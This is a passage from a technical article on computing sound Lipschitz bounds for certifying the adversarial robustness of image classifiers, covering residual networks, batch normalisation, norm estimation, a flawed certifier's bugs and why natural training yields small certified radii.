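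Their experiments support the distinction. Forecasting models based on Mamba, an architecture that multiplies several input-dependent quantities together, have q = 5 without normalisation. Training diverged in 39% of runs with 3 blocks and 94% of runs with 8, but in none after a modification that reduced q to 1. All five runs of a GPT-2 language model without normalisation also diverged, even though q = 1. Normalising the inputs to part of its attention mechanism lowered σ from 2 to 1 and let all five runs finish.

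For σ = 0, the bound on the gradients is (1 + hK)^N, the same expression that limits adversarial amplification, but with a different tolerance. With h = 1 and 32-bit numbers, Gu and colleagues allow a Jacobian norm of up to 39.3 per branch at 24 blocks and 1.52 at 96. The same formula gives a limit of 4.17 for 54 blocks, almost a hundred times the 0.044 that keeps the total amplification below 10.

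A network can be numerically stable without being robust. If each of 54 blocks doubles a perturbation, it grows by a factor of 1.8 × 10¹⁶, which is far below the overflow limit for 32-bit numbers but leaves no useful certified radius. A network can also overflow even though its blocks preserve all distances exactly. For example, a branch that adds 2,000 to the same coordinate for every input has K = 0, so its block leaves distances unchanged. But in 16-bit numbers, which stop at about 65,500, a stack of such blocks that starts from zero overflows at the 33rd block.

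In practice, the two properties can differ greatly in normalisation layers. LayerNorm, which rescales a vector to a standard spread, has the most favourable exponents possible, q = 0 and σ = 0. It adds a small constant ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, but its Jacobian norm can still be as large as about 1/√ε, which is 316 at the common setting of ε = 10⁻⁵. This factor doesn't cause overflow in a single layer, but in a product bound it divides the certified radius by 316.

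## Computing the bound for a given network and keeping it sound

The 1 + K rule requires a value of K for every branch. For a trained network, K must be calculated from the weights, and no step of the calculation can underestimate it. If one factor is too small, the certified radius is too large and the certificate is false. The usual starting point is the product bound, which takes little compute and is sound if every factor is a valid upper bound.

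### The product bound, layer by layer

The bound has to include any normalisation applied before the first layer. Certified radii normally refer to pixel values between 0 and 1, but most image pipelines subtract a mean from each colour channel and divide by a standard deviation. Dividing by 0.25 makes every perturbation four times as long, so this step counts as a layer with a Lipschitz constant of 4.

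For a dense layer, the factor is the spectral norm of its weight matrix. A convolution is also a linear map, but its matrix is far larger than its kernel, the small block of weights that slides over the image. A 3×3 convolution with 64 input and 64 output channels has 36,864 weights, but on a 32×32 image its matrix is 65,536 × 65,536.

Reshaping the kernel into a small matrix and taking that matrix's norm gives the wrong value for the convolution. For example, a 3×3 averaging filter has nine weights of 1/9, which form a vector of length 1/3. But the filter leaves a uniform image unchanged away from the edges, so its true norm is close to 1.

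The Fourier transform gives the correct norm for a layer when the image wraps round at its edges and the filter moves one pixel at a time. It splits the layer's large matrix into one small matrix per frequency, and the largest norm among these is the norm of the layer. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives this result. In the example above, there are 1,024 small matrices, each of size 64×64.

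Most networks pad the image with zeros instead. Zhang and colleagues treat the Fourier result as an approximation in that case, and it can be too low. For a row of three pixels and a filter that subtracts from each pixel its left neighbour, the Fourier formula gives 1.73, but the true norm with zero padding is 1.80. Applying the formula to a larger grid fixes this, provided each dimension grows by at least the kernel width minus one. The zero-padded convolution's matrix is then the larger wrap-around matrix with some rows and columns deleted, and deleting them cannot raise the norm. In the example, the larger grid gives 2, which is a valid upper bound. A stride above 1 only deletes more rows, so the same bound covers it.

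ReLU and tanh have a Lipschitz constant of 1 and the sigmoid has a constant of 1/4, but Luo and colleagues list about 1.1 for Swish and 1.13 for GELU. If GELU replaced the ReLU after each addition in a 54-block network, treating its constant as 1 would make the bound about 700 times too small.

When the windows do not overlap, average pooling over k×k windows has a Lipschitz constant of 1/k, and max pooling has a constant of 1. The original ImageNet ResNets use max pooling with 3×3 windows that move two pixels at a time, so a single value can be the largest in four windows. Raising that value changes four outputs by the same amount, so the constant is √4 = 2.

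A residual block contributes a factor of s + K to the bound, where s and K are the Lipschitz constants of its shortcut and residual branch. Luo and colleagues prove that, for any network without loops, multiplying the constants along each path from input to output and adding the products gives a valid bound. Two residual blocks with identity shortcuts have four paths, which give 1 + K₁ + K₂ + K₁K₂ = (1 + K₁)(1 + K₂). Multiplying block by block gives the same number without listing every path, and 54 blocks have 2⁵⁴ of them. The path rule is useful when skip connections overlap.

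For a ResNet with ReLU activations and two convolutions per branch, the whole bound is

L ≤ a · b₀‖W₀‖ · m · ∏ᵢ (sᵢ + bᵢ₁‖Wᵢ₁‖ · bᵢ₂‖Wᵢ₂‖) · (1/n) · ‖U‖.

Here a is the factor from pre-processing, W₀ is the first convolution, and m is the constant of the max pooling (1 if there is none). In block i, Wᵢ₁ and Wᵢ₂ are the convolutions and sᵢ is the constant of the shortcut. The final average pooling covers an n×n grid, and U is the last dense layer. Each b is the factor of the batch normalisation that follows a convolution. Blocks with three convolutions have a third pair of factors. The sharper certificate for pairs of classes uses ‖w_c − w_j‖ instead of √2·‖U‖.

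### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation standardises each channel and then multiplies it by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift. During training it uses the mean and variance of the current batch, so the output for one image depends on the other images. At test time it uses stored values, and the layer simply multiplies each channel by

γ / √(σ² + ε)

and adds a constant. In this formula σ² is the stored variance and ε a small number that prevents division by zero. The factor b is the largest absolute value of this expression over the channels. It exceeds 1 whenever |γ| is larger than √(σ² + ε) in some channel. With γ = 1 and a variance of 0.04, it is 5.

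Zhang and colleagues derive this factor, but their formula for a whole ResNet assumes that the factor is at most 1. They argue that γ is usually close to σ in practice. They use the formula to compare types of architecture, not to certify inputs. A certificate based on it would be unsound.

Suppose that both convolutions in every branch have norm 0.2 and that each batch normalisation has a factor of 5. The true K is then (0.2 × 5)² = 1. Omitting the batch normalisation factors gives K = 0.04 and a bound of 8.3 for 54 blocks, so a margin of 10 would certify a radius of 0.85 instead of the correct 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁶. In a network with one channel, positive inputs and no shifts, every such block doubles its input, so the smaller radius isn't just an effect of a loose bound.

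The convolution norms alone are almost uninformative in such a network. Halving all the weights of a convolution and recomputing the stored statistics cuts the variance to a quarter and doubles the batch normalisation factor (ignoring ε), so the network computes the same function as before. A formula that leaves out batch normalisation would nonetheless give a smaller bound, and repeated halving could bring it as close as desired to the product of the constants of the shortcuts and the outer layers.

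Where batch normalisation directly follows a convolution, it is best to merge the two by multiplying the weights of each output channel by that channel's batch normalisation factor, and then to compute the norm of the result. The merged norm never exceeds the product of the separate norms and is often smaller. For example, suppose a convolution multiplies one channel by 0.1 and another by 1, and batch normalisation then multiplies them by 10 and 1. The separate norms are 1 and 10, with a product of 10, but the merged layer leaves both channels unchanged and has norm 1.

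### Why the exact constant is out of reach

The product bound multiplies worst cases that may never occur together, so the exact Lipschitz constant would be preferable. Finding it for a ReLU network means searching over patterns of active neurons. For any given pattern, the network is linear with a fixed Jacobian, but n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ patterns.

The search is hard even with one hidden layer, because it includes Max-Cut, the NP-hard problem of dividing the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. To turn a connected graph into a network, we give every edge a direction and create one input per edge and one ReLU neuron per node. Each neuron adds the inputs of the edges that leave its node and subtracts those of the edges that enter it. The network's output is the sum of all the neurons' outputs.

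If exactly one of the neurons at the ends of an edge is active, the output changes at a rate of 1 or −1 as that edge's input changes. If both are active, the input cancels out, and if neither is active, it has no effect. The squared length of the gradient is therefore the number of edges between active and inactive neurons. Every division of the neurons into two non-empty groups occurs for some input, so the Lipschitz constant is the square root of the number of edges in the largest cut.

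The largest cut of a triangle has two edges, so its network has a Lipschitz constant of √2, or about 1.41, while the product bound is 3. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2018), in *RecurJac*, report the corresponding result for ℓ∞ perturbations, where the relevant quantity is the ℓ1 norm of the gradient and maximising it is again equivalent to Max-Cut.

Unless P = NP, every polynomial-time method fails to compute the exact Lipschitz constant of some networks, but its bound can still be much tighter than the product bound.

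### Tighter bounds and what they cost

The product bound can greatly overestimate a network's Lipschitz constant. For example, the residual branch of the block x − ReLU(x) has K = 1, so the 1 + K rule gives the block a bound of 2. But the block outputs 0 for positive x and x for negative x, so its true constant is 1. In a stack of these blocks, the true constant stays at 1 while the product bound doubles with each block.

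The rule takes into account that the slope of ReLU is at most 1 in size, but not that it is never negative. Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, use both facts through a loop transformation, a technique from control theory. It splits the activation into a linear part with the middle slope and a remainder:

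ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2.

The block becomes x/2 − |x|/2. The term x/2 and the remainder |x|/2 each have a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, so adding them gives a bound of 1, which is the block's exact constant.

For a residual block x + G·ReLU(Wx), where W and G are the merged linear layers before and after the activation, the same step gives

‖I + ½GW‖ + ½‖G‖‖W‖.

Fazlyab and colleagues prove that this bound never exceeds the usual 1 + ‖G‖‖W‖. How much smaller it is depends on the direction of the branch's output relative to the input. For x + ReLU(x), the branch acts in the same direction as the input, so the bound remains 2, which is also the true Lipschitz constant.

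LipLT, their method for a whole network, multiplies the linear parts of successive layers together before taking norms, so that stretching in one layer and shrinking in the next can cancel. The number of norm calculations grows with the square of the depth. For 54 layers that is roughly 1,500 norms instead of 54, although a GPU can compute many of them in parallel.

The next table gives Fazlyab and colleagues' bounds on how fast the difference between two class scores can change in three convolutional networks without skip connections. The last column bounds each difference directly and averages the results over all pairs of classes.

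| Dataset | Product bound, √2·L | Loop-transformed, √2·L | Loop-transformed, by class pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2,760 | 420 | 64 |
| CIFAR-10 | 140 | 23 | 11 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 2,057 | 60 | 9.5 |

On the MNIST network, the product bound certified barely 1% of test images at a radius of 1.58, whereas the new loop-transformed bound gave a certified robust accuracy of 63.4%. But the team had trained these networks with a penalty that used the loop-transformed bound, which pushed that bound down. The gain may be smaller on a network trained in another way.

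LipSDP, a method from 2019, takes more account of direction. Consider two inputs to x − ReLU(x) that differ by Δx, and let Δr be the difference between their ReLU outputs. Because the slope lies between 0 and 1, Δr has the same sign as Δx and is no larger in size. Hence Δr(Δx − Δr) ≥ 0. The squared difference between the block's outputs is

(Δx − Δr)² = Δx² − 2Δr(Δx − Δr) − Δr².

Neither of the subtracted terms can be negative, so the result is at most Δx² and the constant is at most 1. In a larger network, each neuron gives one such inequality. LipSDP multiplies each inequality by a coefficient and adds them together. It uses semidefinite programming (a form of convex optimisation over matrices) to find the coefficients that give the smallest provable bound on the constant.

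The amount of computation rises quickly with width. Even for one layer, the matrix in the optimisation has a row for every input and every neuron. The first blocks of ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 work with 16,384 values, so a single layer would need a matrix with 32,768 rows. Fazlyab and colleagues describe the method as restricted to small models, and say that a variant exploiting the layered structure handles larger networks but still does not scale far enough for training.

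Bound propagation works on a region around one input instead of the whole input space. RecurJac first computes an interval for the value entering each neuron, valid for every input in the region. A ReLU's slope is 1 if its interval is entirely positive, 0 if the interval is entirely negative, and otherwise can be anything from 0 to 1. The algorithm then works backwards from the output to compute lower and upper limits for every entry of the Jacobian. A norm calculated from these limits bounds the local Lipschitz constant.

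For x − ReLU(x) in a ball of radius 0.5 around x = 1, the ReLU's input lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The ReLU's slope is therefore 1 throughout the ball, so the Jacobian is 1 − 1 = 0 and the local Lipschitz constant is also 0. A ball of the same radius around x = 0.2 includes negative inputs, where the ReLU's slope is 0, so the bound returns to 1.

Intervals widen with each layer. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh say that an earlier algorithm, Fast-Lip, gave useful certificates only for networks with fewer than four layers. RecurJac slows this widening by merging neurons with known slopes into the neighbouring weight matrices, which makes the remaining network shallower. Its local Lipschitz constants were up to a hundred times smaller than those of earlier methods. For a network with H layers, it takes at most H times as long as Fast-Lip.

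A local Lipschitz bound has to be recalculated for every input and region size. Fazlyab and colleagues question whether this is worthwhile, because verifiers that bound the scores directly can be more accurate with a similar amount of computation. Such a verifier is probably the better choice for someone certifying a few important inputs.

None of these bounds is best for every network. The table gives their values for three small functions. The second applies x − ReLU(x) to one coordinate and leaves another unchanged, and the third is the triangle network. Bound propagation covers the whole input space in this comparison, so it treats every slope as unknown.

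| Function | True constant | Product bound | Loop-transformed | LipSDP | Bound propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x − ReLU(x) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, plus an unchanged coordinate | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Triangle network | 1.41 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.73 |

In the second row, the loop-transformed bound adds the largest effect of the linear part (1) to the largest effect of the remainder (1/2). These effects occur in different coordinates, so they cannot both reach their maximum for the same perturbation.

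### Power iteration and Gram iteration

All these bounds rely on numerical routines, and the most common one, power iteration, underestimates the spectral norm, which can make the bound too low to be sound. To estimate the spectral norm of a matrix M, power iteration starts from a random vector v and repeatedly replaces it with MᵀMv, rescaled to length 1. The vector gradually turns towards the direction that M stretches most. The estimate is ‖Mv‖, the amount by which M stretches the current vector.

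A matrix stretches a unit vector by at most its spectral norm, so the estimate approaches the norm from below. Stopping early makes the bound too small and the radius too large. If the starting vector is perpendicular to the most-stretched direction, the iteration never finds that direction in exact arithmetic.

Small errors in the norm estimates compound with depth. Suppose a network has 54 blocks with two convolutions per branch, and each convolution has a true norm of 1. If each estimate is 1% too low, the computed bound is too small by a factor of 1.7.

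Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm of a matrix M from above. It replaces M with MᵀM, which squares every singular value, and repeats this n times. It then computes the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and takes the square root n times to undo the squaring. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, so the result is an upper bound after any number of steps. It becomes accurate quickly because repeated squaring makes the largest singular value dominate the others.

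The table compares the two methods on a matrix with singular values 1 and 0.9, whose spectral norm is 1. Power iteration starts from a vector with three times as much weight on the singular vector for 0.9 as on the one for 1.

| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.910 | 1.345 |
| 1 | 0.915 | 1.134 |
| 2 | 0.921 | 1.046 |
| 3 | 0.929 | 1.011 |
| 4 | 0.939 | 1.001 |

After four steps, power iteration's estimate is still 6% too low, while Gram iteration's is 0.1% too high. Each Gram step takes more computation because it multiplies two matrices instead of a matrix and a vector. Power iteration is a reasonable choice during training, when the estimate only guides the weight updates, but the final certificate needs an upper bound.

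### A certifier that approved non-robust inputs

Implementation errors can do far more damage than early stopping. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) examines the code that Leino and colleagues published for GloRo, their method for training networks with small global bounds. It describes three ways to make the code certify inputs that are not robust.

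One fault was in the rescaling step of power iteration. To avoid dividing by zero, the code added 10⁻⁹ to the vector's length before dividing. This is harmless for a vector of ordinary length, but for a layer with very small weights the added number can exceed the length, so the vector shrinks at every step and the estimated norm becomes too small.

Tobler and colleagues exploited this with an MNIST network that had 98.45% accuracy and no robustness training. They repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last, which leaves the network's behaviour and true Lipschitz constant essentially unchanged. The certifier still gave a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58. Attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the test images it had certified, so at most 13.2% of the 10,000 test images were robust.

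The code also mishandled ties. When comparing the predicted class with its rivals, it should have left out only the predicted class, but it left out every class with the same score. If all the scores were equal, no rivals remained and the code certified the input at any radius, even though such an input lies on a decision boundary. Tobler and colleagues used gradient descent to find inputs with all scores equal to zero for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 models.

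The remaining fault came from floating-point arithmetic, which stores numbers with a limited range and number of digits. In a toy network with weights of about 10⁻³⁸, the code computed Lipschitz constants of exactly zero, so it certified every output at every radius.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks mathematically whether code meets its specification. Their program uses Gram iteration with exact fractions. To keep the fractions short, it cuts them off after 16 decimal places and adds a proved limit on the resulting error. It also rounds square roots up. The proof covers the code itself but assumes a few standard facts of linear algebra.

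They compared the two certifiers on networks trained with GloRo. On these, the unverified code's results were close to the verified ones.

| Dataset | Radius | Accuracy | CRA, original code | CRA, verified code | Time to compute the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.41% | 95.40% | 17 minutes |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 89.1% | 79.57% | 79.54% | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.7% | 36.17% | 35.95% | 19 hours |

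The program computes the bounds once per network and then needs about 8 milliseconds per output. Sound calculation lowers certified accuracy only slightly, at least for networks with small bounds. But the verified program supports only dense ReLU networks without bias terms. It can't handle convolutions, batch normalisation or skip connections, so anyone certifying a ResNet still has to rely on code without this kind of proof.

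### When the network itself rounds

The Dafny proof assumes that the network also uses exact arithmetic, so it does not address the gap that Murray identified between exact and deployed networks. Rounding makes a function jump between values. If a function rounds to two decimal places, the inputs 0.0049 and 0.0051 give outputs of 0.00 and 0.01, so the outputs differ by 50 times as much as the inputs. This ratio grows without limit as the two inputs approach 0.005 from opposite sides, so no finite Lipschitz constant exists.

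Murray handles this by keeping the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and separately bounding the rounding error throughout the perturbation ball. In a simplified version of the argument, suppose that rounding never changes any score by more than D within the ball. The computed lead of one class over another can then differ from the exact lead by up to 2D, both at the original input and at the perturbed one. With L_cj as the Lipschitz bound for that score difference, the prediction is safe at radius ε if

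computed lead > ε · L_cj + 4D.

The method also has to rule out overflow. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, a proof-checking system, and tested it on dense networks for images, tables and problems with many classes. Accounting for rounding removed relatively few certificates. Running the network at high precision before deployment tightened the error bound and recovered many of the lost certificates.

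Rounding is a larger concern in low-precision formats. In most 1-Lipschitz networks, the certificates depend on every layer having a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The bfloat16 format, common in deep learning, rounds each number with a relative error of up to about 0.4%. If rounding raised the norm of each of 100 layers from 1 to 1.004, the product of the norms would be about 1.49, and certificates based on L = 1 would be about 49% too large.

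Training at low precision is harmless if an upper bound is computed afterwards from the weights that the deployed network uses. Running the network at low precision also requires a bound on D. Between 0.25 and 0.5, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 1/512 apart, which is about 1% of the 0.20 margin that a 1-Lipschitz network needs at a radius of 36/255. Errors from earlier layers add to this.

### Checks for a Lipschitz certificate

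- Put the network in test mode and include pre-processing, so that the radius refers to the original pixel values.
- Compute each convolution's norm for its actual padding and image size, not from a reshaped kernel.
- Calculate every batch normalisation factor from the stored variance, and merge it with the preceding convolution where possible.
- Look up the constant of each activation function, and check whether pooling windows overlap.
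- Use Gram iteration or another proved upper bound for the final norms. Do not reuse estimates from training.
- Require the margin to be strictly larger than the threshold, and test an input with tied scores.
- In a ReLU network, halve the weights and biases of one layer and double the weights of the next. The certified radii should stay the same.
- Attack the certified inputs. A single success within a certified radius proves that the certificate is wrong.
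- State the number format of the deployed network and whether the guarantee covers its rounding errors.

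## What the bounds say about naturally trained networks

For a naturally trained ResNet-110, the product bound is about 2 × 10¹⁰, so a margin of 10 certifies a radius of only 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. A search for steep slopes close to an input finds a constant of 235, about a hundred million times smaller, so most of the failure to certify a useful radius seems to come from the bound. But even if 235 were a proven bound, an input would need a margin of 47 to be certified at a radius of 36/255, so a better bound alone would probably not be enough.

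### Two measurements of ResNet-110

Both constants come from *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025). Randomised smoothing usually starts from networks trained on noisy images, so the paper also covers four ResNet-110s trained with Gaussian noise. In the table, σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel value, and only the first row shows natural training.

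| Training noise σ | Local estimate | Product bound | Product bound ÷ local estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 235 | 2.34 × 10¹⁰ | 1.0 × 10⁸ |
| 0.12 | 27 | 1.03 × 10¹² | 3.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| 0.25 | 25 | 3.19 × 10¹² | 1.3 × 10¹¹ |
| 0.50 | 19 | 9.71 × 10⁹ | 5.1 × 10⁸ |
| 1.0 | 3.8 | 1.32 × 10¹¹ | 3.5 × 10¹⁰ |

The local estimate falls as the noise grows, to less than a sixtieth of its original value. The product bound shows no such trend. Ranking the five networks by product bound would put the naturally trained one second best, although its local estimate is by far the worst.

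A modest overestimate in each block is enough to produce the gap between the product bound and the local estimate. If all 54 blocks contributed equally and the other layers had constants of 1, the product bound would correspond to 56% growth per block and the local estimate to 11%.

The product bound holds for every input. For the local estimate, Delattre and colleagues used gradient ascent to search a ball of radius 0.15 around an input, which is just large enough to contain every perturbation up to 36/255. This search gives only a lower bound on the local Lipschitz constant, so it cannot certify robustness. They do not specify whether each value is an average or a maximum over images.

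The same search was also run on LiResNet, a residual network designed to have a small product bound. Without training noise, the local estimate was 22 and the product bound was 37. With training noise of 0.50, they were 4.8 and 6. Both estimates are within a factor of 1.7 of the product bound, which is a proven limit. A poor search is therefore unlikely to explain why the estimate and the bound differ by a factor of a hundred million on ResNet-110, although LiResNet may be easier to search.

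It is less clear whether the estimates describe the network's class probabilities or its scores. Delattre and colleagues define F as the function that returns class probabilities, but they call F "the network" when they discuss these results, and a product of layer constants normally bounds the scores. Elsewhere they use a constant of 4 for the probabilities and say it is based on a LiResNet trained with noise of 0.50, which suggests that the local estimates refer to probabilities too. Softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2 in the ℓ2 norm, so if 235 is the constant for the probabilities, the constant for the scores is at least 470.

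### Looseness and real sensitivity

The ResNet-56 example from Brau and colleagues helps translate these constants into distances. At one CIFAR-10 image, that network's margin of 10.2 fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. Combining this margin with the constants of the naturally trained ResNet-110 is only an illustration, because they come from different networks. It also assumes that 235 is the constant for the scores and that both papers measure distance in the original pixel values.

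| Source of the radius | Constant | Radius | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product bound, ResNet-110 | 2.34 × 10¹⁰ | 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Certified, if the network had this margin |
| Local estimate, ResNet-110 | 235 | 0.031 | Not a proof |
| Decision boundary, ResNet-56 | – | about 0.07 | No certificate can exceed it |
| 1-Lipschitz network, same image | 1 | about 0.24 | Certified |

The product bound gives a radius of about one thirteen-millionth of a single step in one pixel value. If the constant for the scores is 470, the radius from the local estimate drops to 0.015.

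Two separate problems keep the certified radius small. One is looseness, meaning that the computed bound is much larger than the slopes a small perturbation can meet. The other is real sensitivity, meaning that the decision boundary is close to the image. If r is the true distance to the boundary and ε is the radius one would like to certify, the shortfall is the product of two factors:

ε / certified radius = (ε / r) × (r / certified radius).

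The ratio ε/r measures sensitivity, and r/certified radius measures looseness. With ε = 36/255 and r = 0.07, sensitivity is a factor of 2 and looseness is a factor of about 230 million. Looseness accounts for nearly all the shortfall, but removing it entirely would only raise the certified radius to 0.07, about half of ε.

A better calculation on the same weights can tighten a loose bound, but making the network less sensitive requires different weights. Brau and colleagues warn that a better estimate of L does not automatically enlarge the certificates, because ordinary training has not pushed the decision boundary away from the inputs. More precisely, a smaller valid bound always gives a larger radius, but never one that reaches past the boundary. The 1-Lipschitz network's radius of 0.24 at the same image shows that the image itself does not rule out a larger radius.

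### Telling the two apart

An attack tests sensitivity directly, because any adversarial input it finds puts an upper limit on r. If it finds none, the network may be robust around that input, or the attack may be too weak to find one.

The Jacobian norm at any data point is a lower bound on the global Lipschitz constant L, so the largest such norm limits the radius that any method based on L could certify. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) computed these norms for a ResNet18 on the whole ImageNet training set, and its figures imply a maximum of about 279. An image would therefore need a margin of at least 56 for such a method to certify a radius of 36/255.

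That margin is probably an underestimate. Khromov and Singh say they divided each colour channel of their ImageNet images by a standard deviation of about 0.225. If they took the derivatives after this step, the maximum with respect to the original pixel values is about 1,200, and the margin needed is over 240.

This test requires a lot of computation. For a ResNet50, the Jacobian of a single ImageNet picture has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns, and Khromov and Singh estimate that evaluating all 1.2 million training images takes almost as much computation as training the network. A sample is a reasonable substitute. For the ResNet18, random subsets of 50,000 images gave an average maximum of 221, which is 21% too low, and subsets of 200,000 gave 249, or 11% too low.

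The steepest slopes might still lie away from the data. Khromov and Singh examined this with a classifier on a square in the plane, trained on 45 points. The largest Jacobian norm at those points was 135.8. Over a million points spread across the square, the largest was only 144.2, while the product bound was 389.1. The slopes were steepest along the decision boundary, which ran close to the training points.

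The result may not carry over to images, because a million points can cover a square but not the space of ImageNet pictures. Evidence from larger networks supports it, however. Khromov and Singh took the 1,000 ImageNet pictures with the highest norms for the ResNet18 and averaged them in pairs. The distribution of norms shifted upwards by less than a factor of two. For six convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, they used an attack to move the training images by up to 0.5, and the largest norm changed by less than 6%, sometimes downwards.

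These results concern the maximum sensitivity over a whole dataset, and a typical image can be much less sensitive. For ResNet20 and ResNet56 on CIFAR-10, the Jacobian norms have a long right tail, so most images lie in fairly smooth regions and a few in very steep ones. Even the exact global Lipschitz constant would therefore underestimate the robust radius of most images.

Attacks and Jacobian norms only give lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant, so they cannot prove that an upper bound is loose. The true constant could lie anywhere between the two. *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) reports an MNIST network with a product bound of 727 and a largest measured slope of 19.3. The product bound is therefore at most 38 times too large, but it could in principle be exact.

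To prove that an upper bound is loose, one needs a smaller upper bound. Fazlyab and colleagues' loop-transformed bound, for example, proves that the product bound for their MNIST network was at least 6.6 times too large. Delattre and colleagues report no tighter upper bound for ResNet-110, so the factor of a hundred million is strong evidence of looseness, but not proof.

An upper bound may also be smaller because it covers a smaller region. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of affine-ReLU functions* (2020) gives local upper bounds for small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and for AlexNet, an 11-layer ImageNet network. For small perturbations, these bounds were well below the product bound, and they rose as the region grew. A small local bound therefore does not prove that a large global bound is loose, since the network may be steeper outside the local region.

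### How the bounds move during training

The lower bound and the product bound both rise during natural training. Khromov and Singh trained fully connected networks with one hidden layer on MNIST1D, a small dataset whose inputs have 40 values. Their lower bound was the largest Jacobian norm over the training set. With 256 hidden neurons, the lower bound grew 63-fold during training and the product bound 66-fold. With 65,536 neurons, the lower bound grew 40-fold and the product bound 10-fold.

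The growth continues long into training. In one run of the narrower network, the lower bound was 0.37 before training, 9.9 after 10,000 passes through the data and 19.4 after 50,000. Both bounds also rose when Khromov and Singh replaced the usual cross-entropy loss with squared error.

Margins tend to grow during training, so the radii do not necessarily shrink when the Lipschitz constant grows. Khromov and Singh tracked only the constants, but an evaluation that follows a network through training should also record the margins.

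For a ResNet50 on ImageNet, the product bound was around 10²⁷ before training began, and the gap between it and the lower bound reached about 40 orders of magnitude. Khromov and Singh fitted trends to the last third of training. In these trends, the product bound grew about 19-fold between epochs 60 and 90, while the lower bound grew by 22%. Most of the late increase in the product bound was therefore not matched by steeper slopes at the data.

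The product bound is not strictly sound, because it gives max pooling a Lipschitz constant of 1 even where the windows overlap and because it relies on power iteration. These errors are far too small to affect a gap of 40 orders of magnitude, but they would matter in a robustness certificate.

### How the bounds move with depth and width

The gap between the lower bound and the product bound widens with depth. Khromov and Singh trained fully connected networks with one to five hidden layers of 64 neurons on MNIST1D. From two layers upwards, the trained networks' lower bound grew roughly as depth squared and their product bound as depth to the power 3.3. Before training, the lower bound fell with depth and the product bound rose slightly. The deeper networks' greater sensitivity therefore came from training, and someone who had measured only untrained networks would have expected sensitivity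 to fall with depth.

Width has a less regular effect. The next table gives the largest Jacobian norm on the training set for six convolutional networks, each trained once on CIFAR-10. The width is the number of channels in the first layer, and later layers have two, four and eight times as many.

| Width | 5 | 7 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound on L | 148 | 634 | 756 | 172 | 124 | 106 |

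The peak is close to the interpolation threshold, the size at which a network has about as many parameters as there are training images. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, the threshold is between widths 11 and 12. Khromov and Singh suggest that a network near this size can only just fit the data and does so with abrupt changes, while a wider one can fit it more smoothly. The test loss followed the same pattern, known as double descent.

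The product bound does not always track the lower bound. The two rose and fell together for convolutional networks on CIFAR-100, but for fully connected networks on MNIST1D, the product bound seemed to keep rising at large widths, where the lower bound had fallen. Someone who looked only at the product bound could therefore conclude that widening a network made it more sensitive when it had made it less sensitive.

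In *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared both bounds with attacks. They trained fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST and ResNets on CIFAR-10, using ten widths of each. They then attacked 1,000 test images per network with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a small step to raise the loss and then returns the image to the permitted ball. They repeated the test with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, one of which doesn't use gradients. The larger networks kept more of their accuracy under both PGD and AutoAttack. The researchers also checked for known attack failures and found none.

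The product bound did not decrease meaningfully with size, so it did not reflect this improvement. The lower bound matched the attack results for the ResNet and the fully connected network, giving smaller constants where accuracy under attack was higher. Gupta and colleagues do not claim the same for the convolutional network.

The lower bound is the largest gradient norm of any difference between two class scores, taken over the test images and 100 noisy copies of each. It already accounts for the factor √2 in the certificate. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.125 and moves a CIFAR-10 image by a distance of about 7, roughly 50 times the radius of 36/255, so the constants describe a much wider region than these certificates need. They are useful for comparing networks of different sizes, but a search within 36/255 of a particular image would be more informative about the radius there.

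## Why natural training does not produce certifiable networks

Naturally trained networks have very large product bounds and decision boundaries close to their inputs, and natural training penalizes neither. A certified radius depends on the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant, whereas cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, depends only on the scores at the training inputs. This explains why training can produce a network with small certified radii, but not why it usually does. To explain the usual outcome, researchers have studied the random weights from which training starts, the solutions that gradient descent converges to, and the number of parameters a network needs to fit its data smoothly.

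### Cross-entropy does not measure the radius

A two-class network can classify an input x by the sign of a single score f(x). If the label y is 1 or −1, a correct prediction has margin m = y·f(x) and cross-entropy loss ln(1 + e^(−m)). Its certified radius is m/L, but the Lipschitz constant L does not appear in the loss.

Suppose there are two training inputs on a line, x = −1 with label −1 and x = 1 with label 1. The table compares three functions that classify both correctly. One of them, the steep step, is −10 up to x = 0.8, then rises with slope 100 to reach 10 at x = 1, and stays at 10 after that.

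| Function | Margin at both inputs | L | Loss | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = x | 1 | 1 | 0.313 | 1 |
| f(x) = 10x | 10 | 10 | 0.000045 | 1 |
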